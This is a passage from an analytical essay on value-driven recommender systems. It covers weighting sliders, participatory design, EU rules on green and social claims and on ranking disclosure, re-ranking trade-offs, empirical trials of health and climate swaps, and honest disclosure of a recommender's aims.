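The choice of sliders also affects the weights. A user who sets all 25 to 8 may think she has given health and the environment equal weight, but health gets 52% because 13 of the sliders concern it, while the environment gets 12%. Asikis and colleagues chose the sliders partly based on the data they had, and merged or removed preferences that were too similar or had too little data.

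Participants rarely changed their settings much, which the researchers take as a sign that the knowledge base made sense to them, but some may not have bothered to adjust them. The researchers had also revised the system more than ten times before the trials, until test users found the ratings easy to justify. Users' approval is therefore weak evidence that the indices are correct, particularly for facts that users can't judge.

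Many users also don't know enough to turn their aims into weights. Someone who wants to avoid heart disease may set "no colours" to 10 and leave "low salt" at 5. She is entitled to her aim, but she is wrong about how to achieve it, and the app will apply her settings anyway. Asikis and colleagues suggest that organisations such as WWF could publish ready-made settings for users to adopt. This seems a good compromise, since users could choose whose judgement to follow and then adjust the settings, though they would need reasons to trust WWF.

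### Designing with the people affected

Sliders give power only to the user, and Ekstrand and colleagues want to share it more widely. They object that designers of recommenders for social good usually still decide what counts as good, while everyone else is at most a subject in their studies. They propose that users, producers and others affected by a system help design it from the beginning. This approach comes from Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to have a say in the technology they used.

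Ekstrand and colleagues describe a scale of participation that runs from consultation to co-production. In consultation, designers informally ask people for their opinions. Involvement gives people more substantial opportunities to contribute to decisions, and participation lets them guide the design process. In co-production, they have an equal say in the project's goals and results, including whether the finished system is good enough to release. If a health app were co-produced, patients and shoppers would help choose the criteria, decide what evidence would show that the app works, and review it after launch.

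Researchers studying fairness interviewed employees of Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, and found many different ideas of what fair recommendations would be. A later project on social media and dating sites held two rounds of focus groups so that people whose profiles or posts the sites recommend could discuss the designers' mathematical measures of fairness and propose their own. Ekstrand and colleagues consider the second round important because designers who turn an interview into a formula can lose something that is obvious to everyone else.

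Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, propose a similar approach for evaluating existing recommenders. The work has four stages: identify the stakeholders, find out what each group values, turn those values into measures and, if necessary, combine the measures. For a fair-trade coffee app, they would count the shopper as a consumer and the company selling the coffee as a provider. Growers and pickers are "upstream" of the provider, and the shopper's family is "downstream". The app company and outside parties such as regulators also have interests. A company can evaluate its recommender this way without changing its ranking, for example to find out whether small cooperatives ever appear near the top.

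Both papers describe difficulties. Companies may hold a single workshop to get approval for a design they have already chosen, which critics call "participation-washing". The measures are also hard to understand, even for experienced designers. For instance, no one can tell from one list of recommendations whether a system treats producers fairly. A panel that can't understand the results will have to trust whoever explains them, so it again faces the problem of judging experts, this time within the design team.

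Another problem, Burke and colleagues note, is that the usual datasets contain little or no information about anyone except consumers. Producers who learn exactly how the system works may misrepresent their products to rank higher. A company that depends on sales may also not want to share power over what it sells. Burke and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working on fairness in industry said they had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable.

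Conflicts between groups are harder still to resolve. Pickers may want wages to count most, while growers want a guaranteed minimum price and shoppers want cheap coffee. Burke and colleagues don't offer a universal way to combine such goals and doubt that one exists. The system's makers could report a separate result for each group, but a ranked list has a single order, so somebody has to decide how much weight each goal gets. Ekstrand and colleagues want the participants to negotiate these weights. They also expect co-design to start with small systems, because no workshop can represent all the world's coffee drinkers and pickers.

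There is little evidence yet that any of this produces better recommendations. Ekstrand and colleagues describe their proposal as forward-looking and say that much of the adaptation of the methods remains. Their suggestion that people will trust a system more if their community helped create it is a hypothesis. Even if it is true, a panel's approval wouldn't show that an emulsifier is harmful, and a toxicologist's approval wouldn't show how much risk people should accept.

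It would make sense for scientists to rule out weightings that conflict with the evidence and for a panel of affected people to choose among the rest. The company would publish both decisions, with the names of those who made them, and would have to explain who picked the panel. Burke and colleagues suggest starting with the organisation that runs the recommender. This is practical because the organisation knows its suppliers and customers, but it could leave out people it would rather not hear from. Ekstrand and colleagues would ask the first participants who else should be included, which is more likely to work if some of those participants come from outside the company's contacts.

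## What the law requires behind a green or social claim

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has set a minimum for what makers of a recommender must disclose about their environmental and social claims. It amends the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), the EU's general law against misleading consumers. The new rules seem needed. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the EEB, a network of environmental groups, reports that three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim and that over half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded.

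The amended law blacklists some practices, which makes them illegal whatever their effect. Other practices are illegal only if they would probably lead an average consumer to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, such as buying a detergent.

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), last updated in June 2026, explains how Commission officials read the new rules. It isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of EU law. The law firm Linklaters (2026) reports that a revision in May clarified that a company can have "green" in its name without making an environmental claim, provided an average consumer wouldn't expect an environmental benefit. The name of the Swedish shopping app Green Guide would probably create that expectation.

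### When a company may write "green"

The blacklist now includes generic environmental claims, such as "green", "eco-friendly" or "climate friendly". A claim is generic if it is written or spoken, isn't part of a sustainability label, and comes without a clear and prominent specification on the same medium. Companies can keep using such words in two ways.

One is to demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". A product can qualify through the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as the Nordic Swan or the Blue Angel, or top performance under another EU law, such as class A for energy use. The performance has to match the claim. Class A can support "energy efficient", but the EU Ecolabel can't support "biodegradable" if its criteria for that type of product don't cover biodegradability. "Sustainable" and "responsible" can't rest on environmental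 performance alone, because they also imply something about people. As in a test of content validity, the evidence has to cover everything the word implies.

The other way is to specify the claim. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a company may write that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if that is true. Similarly, a shop could title a list "Green detergents: carbon footprint at least 30% below our average" (an invented threshold). The specification belongs within the claim or next to it, so a methodology page several clicks away probably wouldn't be enough. The EU Ecolabel doesn't cover food, so makers of green food recommenders will mostly have to specify their claims. Organic food is an exception, because separate EU rules allow producers to call it "eco" or "bio".

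Companies now have to state their criterion beside a phrase such as "green". They don't have to show that a carbon footprint is a good measure of "green", though they take a risk if the criterion covers much less than the word suggests. The blacklist also bans environmental claims about a whole product that are true of only one aspect, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. A shop would have the same problem if it ranked biscuits by their packaging and called the top ones "green biscuits".

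A third ban affects travel sites. Companies may no longer claim that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact on the grounds that they have paid to offset its emissions elsewhere. A booking site can rank flights by estimated emissions, but it can't call a flight climate neutral just because the airline plants trees. The airline may still advertise its tree planting if the advertising isn't misleading.

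### What has to stand behind a label

A sustainability label is a voluntary trust mark, quality mark or equivalent that sets apart and promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Social characteristics include wages, safety at work, human rights and animal welfare, so fair-trade marks also qualify. The blacklist bans every such label unless it is based on a certification scheme or a public authority established it. According to the European Commission, that authority must be in the EU.

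A social claim is therefore much riskier as a badge than as a word. The ban on generic claims covers only environmental claims, so a shop that writes "fair coffee" without explaining it is subject only to the ordinary rules against misleading consumers, which now explicitly mention social characteristics. If the shop adds its own "fair" emblem, it may need a certification scheme.

The directive defines such a scheme through conditions that correspond fairly well to the chain's questions about criteria, claimant and trust:

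| Condition | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The terms and requirements are public | By which criteria? | Whether the criteria capture the value |
| The owner develops the requirements in consultation with relevant experts and stakeholders | On whose word? | Who is relevant, and whether the owner takes their advice |
| Any trader willing and able to comply can join on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms | Why trust it? | Whether small producers can afford it |
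| The owner has procedures for non-compliance and can suspend or withdraw the label | Why trust it? | How often the owner does so |
| A competent third party, independent of both the owner and the trader, monitors compliance by an objective procedure | Why trust it? | Who pays the third party, and how much it can observe |

The third party must meet international, EU or national standards for competence and independence, such as ISO 17065, which covers bodies that certify products. The European Commission accepts that a company may own the label it puts on its own goods, as long as competitors can use it too. The inspector, however, must be a separate legal entity from the label's owner. Fairtrade already has a separate company carry out its audits. Legal separation alone is a weak safeguard because two legally separate companies can still depend on each other for money, so much depends on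 how strictly the standards define independence.

The condition on consultation is also modest, since consultation is the lowest level on the scale of participation that Ekstrand and colleagues describe. A label's owner could listen to coffee pickers and then write the rules without them. The directive leaves the content of the requirements to each scheme. A certificate doesn't fully protect owners, because a label that suggests an environmental benefit is also an environmental claim, and the general rules against misleading claims still apply to it.

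It's less clear whether a grade from A to E is a label, because an A sets a product apart and promotes it, but an E hardly does. If a court decided that Planet-Score was a sustainability label, its makers would probably have to publish much more of the formula, since a scheme's requirements have to be public. The Commission also warns that an average consumer may mistake a green leaf next to a statement about sustainability for a quality mark. A shop that puts a leaf on its recommended products could therefore need outside inspectors, but it wouldn't need them if it gave the same information in a line of text.

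### What a comparison service must explain

A new paragraph in the amended directive, Article 7(7), comes closest to regulating recommenders with an ethical agenda. It applies when a trader provides a service that compares products and informs consumers about their environmental or social characteristics, or about qualities such as durability and recyclability. Three kinds of information then count as "material":

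- the method of comparison
- the products compared and their suppliers
- the measures for keeping the information up to date

Suppose an app compares 12 of the 40 detergents in a supermarket by carbon footprint. Users should be able to find out how the app estimates a footprint, which 12 detergents it considered and who supplies them. Otherwise they might assume that the top-ranked detergent has the lowest footprint of all 40. They should also learn how the company behind the app finds out about changes to a detergent's recipe.

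Leaving out material information, or presenting it unclearly, is illegal as a misleading omission only if it would probably change an average consumer's decision. The European Commission thinks the method should be clear enough for an average consumer to "fully comprehend" it.

That would be hard for a score as complicated as the Green-Score. Everyone would understand "we combine life-cycle data with labels and packaging", but nobody could tell from it how much an organic label counts. Publishing all the rules would be more honest but harder to understand. It is not yet clear whether a short summary accompanied by the full method would satisfy a court.

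The directive's preamble adds that comparisons should be objective. Companies should compare products that serve the same function, use a common method and common assumptions, and choose relevant, verifiable features. An app that gave one detergent's footprint per kilogram and another's per wash would fail this standard. However, a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and this one doesn't specify a functional unit. An app's operator could compare all detergents per kilogram, although some need twice as much for each wash, and argue that this was a common method.

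Article 7(7) covers the chain's question about criteria and adds a useful one about updating. It doesn't require makers to say who chose the criteria or why anyone should believe them. It also doesn't cover commissions or other aims that affect the order of the list.

### What else affects the ranking

Older rules already require some disclosure of ranking criteria. Since 28 May 2022, Article 7(4a) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has applied to companies that let consumers search among products from different sellers. It makes the main ranking parameters and their relative importance material information, which companies must provide in a section that users can easily reach from the search results. The Consumer Rights Directive imposes a similar duty on online marketplaces before a customer buys. The blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans search results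 that don't clearly disclose advertising or payments for a higher position.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the systems' main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters. If users can choose between several ways of ordering a list, the control must be easy to reach from the list itself. Micro and small enterprises are exempt.

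None of these rules requires a marketplace to disclose its exact ranking formula. A marketplace might disclose that it ranks by "relevance, price, sustainability and seller's commission, in that order". Shoppers would then know that sustainability counts for less than price, but not what the marketplace means by sustainability. Article 7(7) can fill that gap where it applies. Shoppers need both kinds of information and may have to look for them in two places.

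### A store filter, a rating app and a chat assistant

Two definitions largely determine who has to comply. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes. A commercial practice is anything a trader does in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, where "product" includes digital services. The new directive didn't change this scope, and none of the Commission's 21 questions and answers covers rating apps or chat assistants. The entries in this table are therefore interpretations of the text, not settled law.

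| Rule | Supermarket's "green" filter | Independent rating app | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on generic claims and uncertified labels | Yes | Unsettled; more likely if the app earns money from sales | Yes if a shop runs it; otherwise unsettled |
| Article 7(7) on comparisons | Unsettled | Probably | Possibly |
| Ranking rules in consumer law | Only if it lists several sellers' products | If users search several sellers' offers | The same, unless it counts as a search engine |
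| Article 27 of the Digital Services Act | Only on a marketplace | Usually not | Doubtful |

The bans apply most clearly to the supermarket, because it promotes goods that it sells. Calling the filter "green" without a specification would be a generic claim about every product that passes. It's less clear whether the filter is a "service which compares products". A filter that hides everything above a certain footprint does compare products with a threshold, but the wording seems to fit comparison sites better. If the supermarket sells only its own stock, the ranking rules don't apply, so it can put high-margin goods first without disclosing this, as long as it doesn't otherwise mislead anyone.

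A rating app's business is comparing products, so Article 7(7) seems to have been written for services like it. The necessary connection with a product exists because the app is itself a digital service that the company supplies. The bans, however, apply to claims in commercial communications, and a company that calls somebody else's detergent "green" isn't obviously advertising it. An app funded by subscriptions resembles a consumer magazine in this respect, but one that earns a commission whenever a user buys the detergent looks much more like an advertiser.

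Whether the ranking rules apply depends more on what an app does than on how it makes money. An app that responds to a search for "bread" with a list of loaves from five nearby bakeries is probably ranking offers, while one that shows a score of 70 for a scanned yoghurt is not. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act will rarely apply to either, because it covers online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, and most rating apps publish their own scores.

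The definitions fit chat assistants worst. If someone asks an assistant for the greenest detergent and it names three, their order could count as a "ranking", which means the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology. If a supermarket runs the assistant, an answer that calls a detergent "eco-friendly" is arguably no different from a shelf sign with the same word, and the answer would have to include the specification. If a general AI company runs it and earns nothing from the sale, the answer looks less like promotion. Advertising or a checkout inside the chat would make it look more like promotion.

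Article 7(7) is also hard to apply in practice when a language model makes the comparison. The model may emphasise carbon in one answer and packaging in the next, so its makers may have no stable method to describe. It would be strange if this excused them, because users would then be told least about the comparisons that are hardest to predict. Makers could avoid the problem by having the assistant retrieve scores from a database with a published method and name that database in its answer.

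### The law that would have checked claims first

In March 2023, the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, the Green Claims Directive, which would have regulated the evidence for environmental claims. According to WKÖ (2026), the Austrian business chamber, its main requirements included a full life-cycle assessment for certain claims and pre-publication checks of environmental claims by an independent, accredited body.

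*Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal* (Fortuna, 2025) reported the Commission's first announcement that it would withdraw the proposed Green Claims Directive. *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026), published on 4 November 2026, proposes to withdraw initiatives that lacked support in the European Parliament and the Council. According to WKÖ, these include the directive. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) counts 18 withdrawn proposals.

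WKÖ, which speaks for Austrian retailers among others, welcomed the decision. It argues that the checks would have been slow and expensive, and that companies would have dropped their claims or taken products off the shelves. The cost is a fair objection, particularly for small producers, who already struggle to pay for certificates. But the withdrawal also has a downside for users. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, writes that only half of a two-part system survived, which leaves companies without a clear way to prove their claims. Two apps can use different methods, disclose them and still rank the same detergents in contradictory ways, and no official standard exists to decide between them. A compulsory life-cycle assessment would have helped with this only if the EU had also fixed the functional unit, the system boundary and the weights.

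Companies therefore answer for their claims mostly after publishing them, and enforcement has barely started. National authorities decide which cases to pursue, and the Commission expects them to consider how serious a breach is and whether the company made reasonable efforts to comply. The rules also apply to goods that were already in shops on 27 September, though companies can cover an old claim with a sticker. Austria allows a further three years for goods that manufacturers had already produced. Greenpeace's *EmpCo* (2026) announces a complaint to the Commission about this exception, which the campaign group considers contrary to EU law. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* promises further spot checks on companies in Germany, followed by legal action against offenders.

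### The gap for health

The new rules on labels and comparisons don't cover "healthy", because it describes neither an environmental nor a social characteristic. The European Commission says that when a service mixes criteria, Article 7(7) still applies to those within its scope. If an app's score were 60% nutrition and 40% carbon footprint, the company would have to explain the 40% so that an average consumer could understand it. Article 7(7) wouldn't require it to explain the other 60%, which users would also need to make sense of the total.

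Manufacturers face stricter rules. Under the EU's regulation on nutrition and health claims, a company that advertises a food as good for health generally has to add a specific EU-authorised claim. The regulation covers commercial communications about food, and its preamble excludes public health authorities' dietary advice and non-commercial information in the press. An independent app falls somewhere between a newspaper and an advertisement, and its business model may again determine which it is closer to. A bakery could therefore need an authorised claim to write "healthy" on a loaf, even if an app can call the same loaf healthy without one.

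The app's makers still have some legal duties. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars traders from misrepresenting a product's main characteristics, including its benefits, risks and composition, and traders should be able to support their factual claims with evidence. The general ranking rules apply to rankings based on health as much as to those based on price. Manufacturers can also go to court over a bad rating, as French producers of cured ham did against Yuka. These rules can deal with a wrong salt figure or a hidden payment, but they are much less suited to a score that gives arbitrary weights to correct facts.

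Gay, Férat and Blatrix Contat (2022), in *Rapport d’information*, proposed a remedy for that. The three French senators, from different political groups, estimated that about a quarter of consumers used apps that rate products. They recommended a public certification of these apps, which would attest that the criteria and their weights were scientifically relevant and that the databases were reliable. They also suggested a guide to good practice, under which apps would:

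- tell users when a product they had scanned got a new score because its recipe had changed
- show a separate score for each dimension instead of one total
- let manufacturers reply to a disputed rating
- explain the scientific debate about a contested but legal substance, rather than simply marking the product down

This would have gone further than the EU directive does, even for green scores, because a public body would have judged whether the criteria were adequate and could have caught, for example, a score that ignored sugar. Certifying the weights is more doubtful, because a state certificate might make one company's value judgement look like a scientific finding.

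The advice about contested substances also favors manufacturers. It protects them from losing points over a suspicion, but disadvantages users who would rather avoid an additive until researchers know more. A separate score for additives, which the senators' second suggestion would allow, seems fairer to both.

Certifying the apps that rate products would also have needed staff. Gay and colleagues report that the French consumer protection authority lost 450 posts between 2010 and 2021 and had only 145 inspectors to check consumer information nationwide. Their report had no legal force, and the EU's 2024 directive requires certification for sustainability labels but not for these apps.

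## How the value competes with the recommender's other aims

Certifying an app's criteria would cover how it scores products but not the order in which it lists them. An app can score every loaf of bread correctly and still list a less healthy one first, because the order also depends on whether the user will like the loaf, whether a nearby shop has it, what it costs and how much the app's makers earn from the sale.

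Some of these aims support the promised value. A healthy loaf improves people's health only if they eat it, so makers of a health recommender have good reason to consider taste, price and stock. A bakery's payment for a higher position, by contrast, gives the user no reason to choose that loaf, though it may help to keep the app free.

### Filters, constraints and re-ranking

Designers usually combine a value with other aims in one of three ways. A filter removes every item below a threshold and sorts the rest by predicted relevance to the user. A constraint requires the finished list to meet a condition, such as containing at least k healthy items. Re-ranking gives every item a new score and sorts by it:

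(1 − w) × relevance + w × value,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose recipe A has a relevance of 0.9 and a health score of 0.2, while recipe B has 0.7 and 0.8. A's new score is 0.9 − 0.7w and B's is 0.7 + 0.1w. The two are equal when w is 0.25, so A leads below that weight and B above it. Now add recipe C, with a relevance of 0.8 and a health score of 0.3, and recipe D, with 0.4 and 0.9. If the app has room for two recipes, it shows the following:

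| Design | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | A | C |
| Filter: health of at least 0.5 | B | D |
| Constraint: at least one recipe with health of 0.5 or more | A | B |
| Re-ranking, w = 0.1 | A | C |
| Re-ranking, w = 0.3 | B | A |
| Re-ranking, w = 0.5 | B | D |

In this example, the two recipes on screen stay the same until the health weight w exceeds one sixth. With w at 0.1, the makers can truthfully claim that their ranking "takes health into account", although users see the same list they would see if health were ignored. The person who sets w therefore decides how much the promise affects what users see, and that may be an engineer watching sales figures rather than the dietitian who wrote the criteria.

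A filter is the strictest way to keep the promise, but it can leave users with recipes they don't want, such as D. A constraint guarantees them a healthy option, but the makers can satisfy it by putting one healthy recipe at the bottom of a long list.

Constraints are more useful when health depends on the whole basket. *Physics-Informed Neuro-Symbolic Recommender System* (2026) describes a grocery recommender that has to meet a user's targets for protein, fat and carbohydrates. Someone who needs 2,000 calories a day shouldn't get a basket that supplies 3,500, even if she would enjoy it. The system also has to specify how much of each item to buy, since quantities determine the basket's nutrients. The re-ranking formula can't account for the basket's totals because it scores each item separately.

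### What a weight leaves out

Like the weights that combine nutrition and processing, w means little to users unless they know the scales. The re-ranker in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* rescales both relevance and carbon footprint to between 0 and 1, but it does so separately for each user for relevance and across the whole catalogue for carbon. If the catalogue contains one product with a footprint of 1,000 kg, the difference between a 20 kg product and a 5 kg product shrinks to about 0.015. If the 20 kg product has a relevance of 0.9 and the 5 kg product 0.7, the 5 kg product ranks first only when the weight on carbon exceeds 0.93. A shop could therefore advertise that carbon makes up 90% of its ranking and still show the 20 kg product first.

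The choice of candidates also limits how much the value can affect recommendations. In the same study, the system first selected the 100 products that the original model scored as most relevant to each user, out of 24,000 in each category, and re-ranked only those. This saves computing time, but no other product could appear, even with all the weight on carbon.

### Tests on recorded data

Researchers mostly test these designs offline, on records of people's past choices. They hide some of each person's choices, let the system recommend a list, and measure recall, the share of the hidden items that appear in the list. A related measure, NDCG, is also higher when those items are near the top. The researchers then check how healthy or green the list is.

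*MORL-A2C* (Vasantlal, Zolla and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to a food recommender that uses data from a US health and nutrition survey. The system picks 20 foods one at a time. During training, it earned one point for a food the user was known to eat and half a point for a food that matched at least one of the user's health needs. These are the same proportions as w = 1/3 in the re-ranking formula. The share of recommended foods that matched a health need rose from 46% to 70%, while recall fell from 25.6% to 23.6%.

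This trade-off may be less favourable than it looks, because the health measure is lenient. *GLEN-Bench* (2026), which uses the same measure, counts a food as suitable if it shares at least one required health or nutrition tag with the user. A salty soup with plenty of fibre could therefore count for someone who needs more fibre and less salt. The researchers also rewarded the system for nearly the same thing they later measured, so a large gain is unsurprising. They found that the system concentrated on a narrow range of foods, which may bore users.

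Vasantlal and colleagues tried eight health weights from 0.1 to 20 and chose 0.5 because it gave the "best balance". Higher weights made the lists healthier but less accurate. The data can show how much each weight reduces accuracy, but not which balance is best. A doctor treating high blood pressure might well accept a larger reduction.

They also found a bug in the evaluation code of the system they had started from. The code mixed up users with table rows, so it could judge one person's choices against another person's recommendations. Fixing this doubled the old system's measured recall, from 12.7% to 25.6%. The bug had a much larger effect than the trade-off under study, so it seems wise not to rely on small differences in accuracy between published systems.

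The relevance estimates are often weak as well. *UMAMI* (2026) tested how well dietary recommenders predict people's food preferences, inferred from what they ate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of the models adapted to the task scored 0.582 and the others scored between 0.525 and 0.563. If a system can barely predict what people like, a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about whether they will like the healthier list.

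The scale used to measure accuracy can also make a loss look small. In *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation*, lists of 20 recipes in random order scored 0.86 out of 1 for accuracy, because 77% of the ratings in the test data were the top mark. One of the best algorithms scored 0.95, so a drop to 0.92 would erase a third of its gain over random order.

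The largest gains come from online shopping. With two of the three models in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, re-ranking cut the average footprint of recommended products by roughly 70 to 86% while reducing NDCG by no more than 5%. With the third model, re-ranking electronics cut the footprint by only 7.6% within the same limit. That model distinguished more sharply between relevant and less relevant products, so reordering its lists lowered NDCG more.

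The researchers estimated the products' footprints with a language model because its errors in kilograms were smaller than those of a simple average of similar products. But the simple average ranked products more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.73 against 0.52, and re-ranking depends on the order being right. Some of the reduction in footprint may come from recommending smaller products. A list of cables has a much lower footprint than a list of laptops, but it won't help someone who needs a laptop.

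Offline tests can't show how people would react to the new list. If someone never saw a lentil soup, we can't tell from the records whether she would have bought it, but the test still counts recommending it as a mistake. Finding out requires a trial in which people choose from the new list.

### Trials in simulated shops

Grummon, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, had 1,201 American adults shop three times in a realistic online store with 5,550 products. The researchers randomly assigned them to health swaps, climate swaps, both or neither for the second and third visits. When someone in the health group tried to add a product graded C, D or F, the store offered similar products graded A or B. In the combined group, a swap had to improve either healthfulness or carbon footprint without making the other worse.

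Participants accepted about a quarter of the swaps. The results are changes relative to the control group:

| Swaps | Health of the groceries (1–100) | Carbon footprint per kg of food | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +4.7 | No clear change | −$1.70 |
| Climate | +2.4 | −39% | −$2.30 |
| Both | +4.0 | −33% | −$1.40 |

Combining the two aims required little compromise here. In addition, 85% of participants approved of health swaps in grocery stores and 77% approved of climate swaps, although participants turned down most of the swaps they were offered. But the store also displayed the grades next to every product, so the trial can't separate the effect of the swaps from that of the grades. A trial from Singapore has the same problem. Nutrition Insight reports that the average Nutri-Score of 328 participants' carts improved from C to B, but the store combined sorting by nutritional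 value with traffic-light labels, feedback on the cart and suggested alternatives.

*Combining positioning and labelling interventions for healthier and more environmentally sustainable products* (Jostock, O'Hagan and Pechey, 2025) did test product order on its own. Its 2,220 British participants each chose at least ten items from a shopping list. Showing healthier products earlier improved the basket's average nutrition score from 35.7 to 33.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Showing greener products earlier cut the basket's environmental score by 24%, but those baskets tended to be slightly less healthy, unlike in the American trial. Whether two values conflict evidently depends on the products on offer.

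This trial doesn't test the central trade-off, because the control group saw products in random order. Moving healthy food up therefore didn't displace products that shoppers particularly wanted or that the shop particularly wanted to sell. A real shop would have to move its bestsellers or sponsored products down.

Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, measured this conflict between health and revenue in a simulated food delivery app with 9,003 British users. In the control group, which had no intervention, the average order contained 1,382 calories. Sorting restaurants and dishes by calories alone cut this by 209, but people also spent less. Sorting by calories divided by price, which moves expensive dishes up, raised spending above the control group's, but the calorie reduction shrank by nearly half, to 117.

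It also changed what the order meant. A 900-calorie dish at £12 has 75 calories per £1, so it ranks above a 600-calorie dish at £6, which has 100. If a delivery company advertised this list as "lighter meals first", users could not guess why the higher-calorie dish was on top.

### Trials with real groceries

People in these simulations didn't spend their own money on food they were going to eat. In *Nudging customers towards healthier food and beverage purchases*, Stuber, Lakerveld and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that the effects of labels in physical shops can be up to 17 times smaller with real customers. They ran a five-week trial with 11,775 shoppers in a Dutch online supermarket. Some saw healthier alternatives on product pages and at the checkout, some saw labels promoting healthy products, and some saw both. None of this had a significant overall effect on the share of healthy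 food people bought.

The supermarket limited what the researchers could do. Staff had to enter the alternatives by hand, so only 6% of unhealthy products had any. The alternatives also appeared at the bottom of the page. The trial is therefore better evidence of how little a shop may be willing to change than of whether a health recommender could work.

A stronger design did work for people with a medical reason to eat less salt. Wu, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an online food shopping intervention to reduce salt purchases*, recruited 185 Australians with high blood pressure who bought their groceries online. For 12 weeks, a browser extension offered half of them alternatives whenever they selected a product. Each alternative had to be in stock, contain less sodium and have an equal or better overall health rating.

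In the group with the extension, 86% switched at least once. Their packaged food contained 204 mg less sodium per 1,000 calories than the control group's, a difference of roughly a fifth of what the researchers had expected people to buy before the trial. The group also received advice by email, which may explain some of the difference. Blood pressure didn't detectably change, but the trial was too small to test this well, as the researchers had originally wanted 1,966 participants for that purpose.

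A retailer can go further and fill the cart in advance. University at Buffalo's *Family grocery purchases improved when online grocery carts were preloaded* (2025) describes a pilot study with the delivery service Instacart, in which families with young children started from a cart of healthy ingredients. The nutritional quality of their groceries improved, and the cost did not rise.

### What an honest disclosure contains

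The explanation chain requires a recommender's makers to declare their other aims and explain how they balance them against the promised value. Karpati and colleagues argue more specifically that fairness to manufacturers requires the app to make clear whenever the order of its recommendations differs from the order of the scores. Otherwise, a bakery with a better score would lose customers to a lower-scoring loaf without anyone knowing why.

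Naming the recommender's aims is the easy part. A full list would include any selection made before the ranking, for instance "we choose from the 100 products you are most likely to buy".

Describing how strongly each aim counts is harder because small weights can have large effects. With w at 0.3, recipe B scores 0.73 and A 0.69. Suppose the makers add a commission term with a weight of 4% and scale the existing score to 96%. If A's producer pays the full commission and B's pays nothing, A scores about 0.702 and B about 0.701, which puts A first. The makers could truthfully state that relevance and health carry 96% of the weight, and users would wrongly conclude that the commission hardly matters.

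Reporting how each aim changes the ranking would be more informative. The makers can run the ranking with and without each aim and publish the difference, for example that commissions change the top product in one search out of eight. They can also put a note beside the affected items: "Recipe B is healthier. We show A first because you are more likely to cook it." A button that sorts the list by health alone would let users see the difference.

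A recommender can also conceal its ethical aims. In the Dutch trial, the supermarket introduced the healthier alternatives as "Also frequently purchased by other customers". The researchers avoided the word "healthy" because interviews had shown that some shoppers distrusted labels that used it. But shoppers who saw this heading couldn't know that the products were selected because they were healthier. A recommender with an ethical agenda should show users the real reason for a suggestion, even when that reason is a good one.

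### Manipulation and trade secrets

Makers may object that sellers would exploit these details. If a bakery learns that relevance depends heavily on reviews, it can buy fake ones. This is a good reason to keep the relevance signals and fraud-detection methods confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide the weights. A bakery that learns that health counts for 30% can respond by making its bread healthier, which is the app's purpose, or by misreporting the salt content. Checking the data would deal with misreporting better than secrecy would, and Karpati and colleagues separately ask for product data that outsiders can't easily manipulate.

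Trade secrets are a more serious concern for companies that have invested heavily in predicting what people want. But the valuable part is usually the relevance model and the customer data behind it, and a rival can't rebuild either from learning that w is 0.3. Re-ranking makes w particularly easy to separate from the model, because the value enters through that one number after the model has finished. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* recommends re-ranking partly because people can inspect and audit the number.

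The separation is harder in a system like the one from Vasantlal and colleagues, where the health weight acts during training and a neural network then picks the foods. The makers could publish the weight of 0.5, but readers couldn't tell from it why one food ranked above another. The makers could still train a second version without the health reward and report how the lists differ.

Contracts with sellers may also forbid a company from publishing commission rates. The company can still label products that rank higher because of a payment, without revealing the amount. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check these labels against the full ranking formula, but would have to do so regularly because the company can change a weight within hours.

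## What explanations do for users

Makers who disclose their criteria, weights and commissions still have to put them in a form people can use. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations in recommender systems, but most tested only one kind.

### Three kinds of explanation

When an app recommends a loaf of bread, its makers can explain three different things:

| What they explain | Example |
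|---|---|
| The recommendation | "This loaf has less salt than the one you picked." |
| The system | "We sort the loaves in stock near you by salt per 100 g." |
| The agenda | "We count salt because too much of it raises blood pressure. Our dietitian chose it on the basis of these studies." |

Someone who learns only that a loaf has less salt doesn't know whether the app also considered fibre, or why salt should determine the recommendation. The explanation chain is mostly about the agenda, though its last two steps also cover the system.

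Hulstijn and colleagues describe how a conversation could lead from one kind of explanation to the next. A user asks for white toast, and the system suggests wholemeal bread because she wants to lose weight. She can ask why the rule behind this advice is right, and then why the system pursues that goal. The last answer has to refer to a value, such as health. Their metrics, however, are mainly for explanations of single recommendations.

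*Tell Me Why* (Starke, Musto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explanations, which describe how the system arrived at a suggestion, from justifications, which give reasons why the user might want it. A justification can be true even if it has nothing to do with why the system chose the item.

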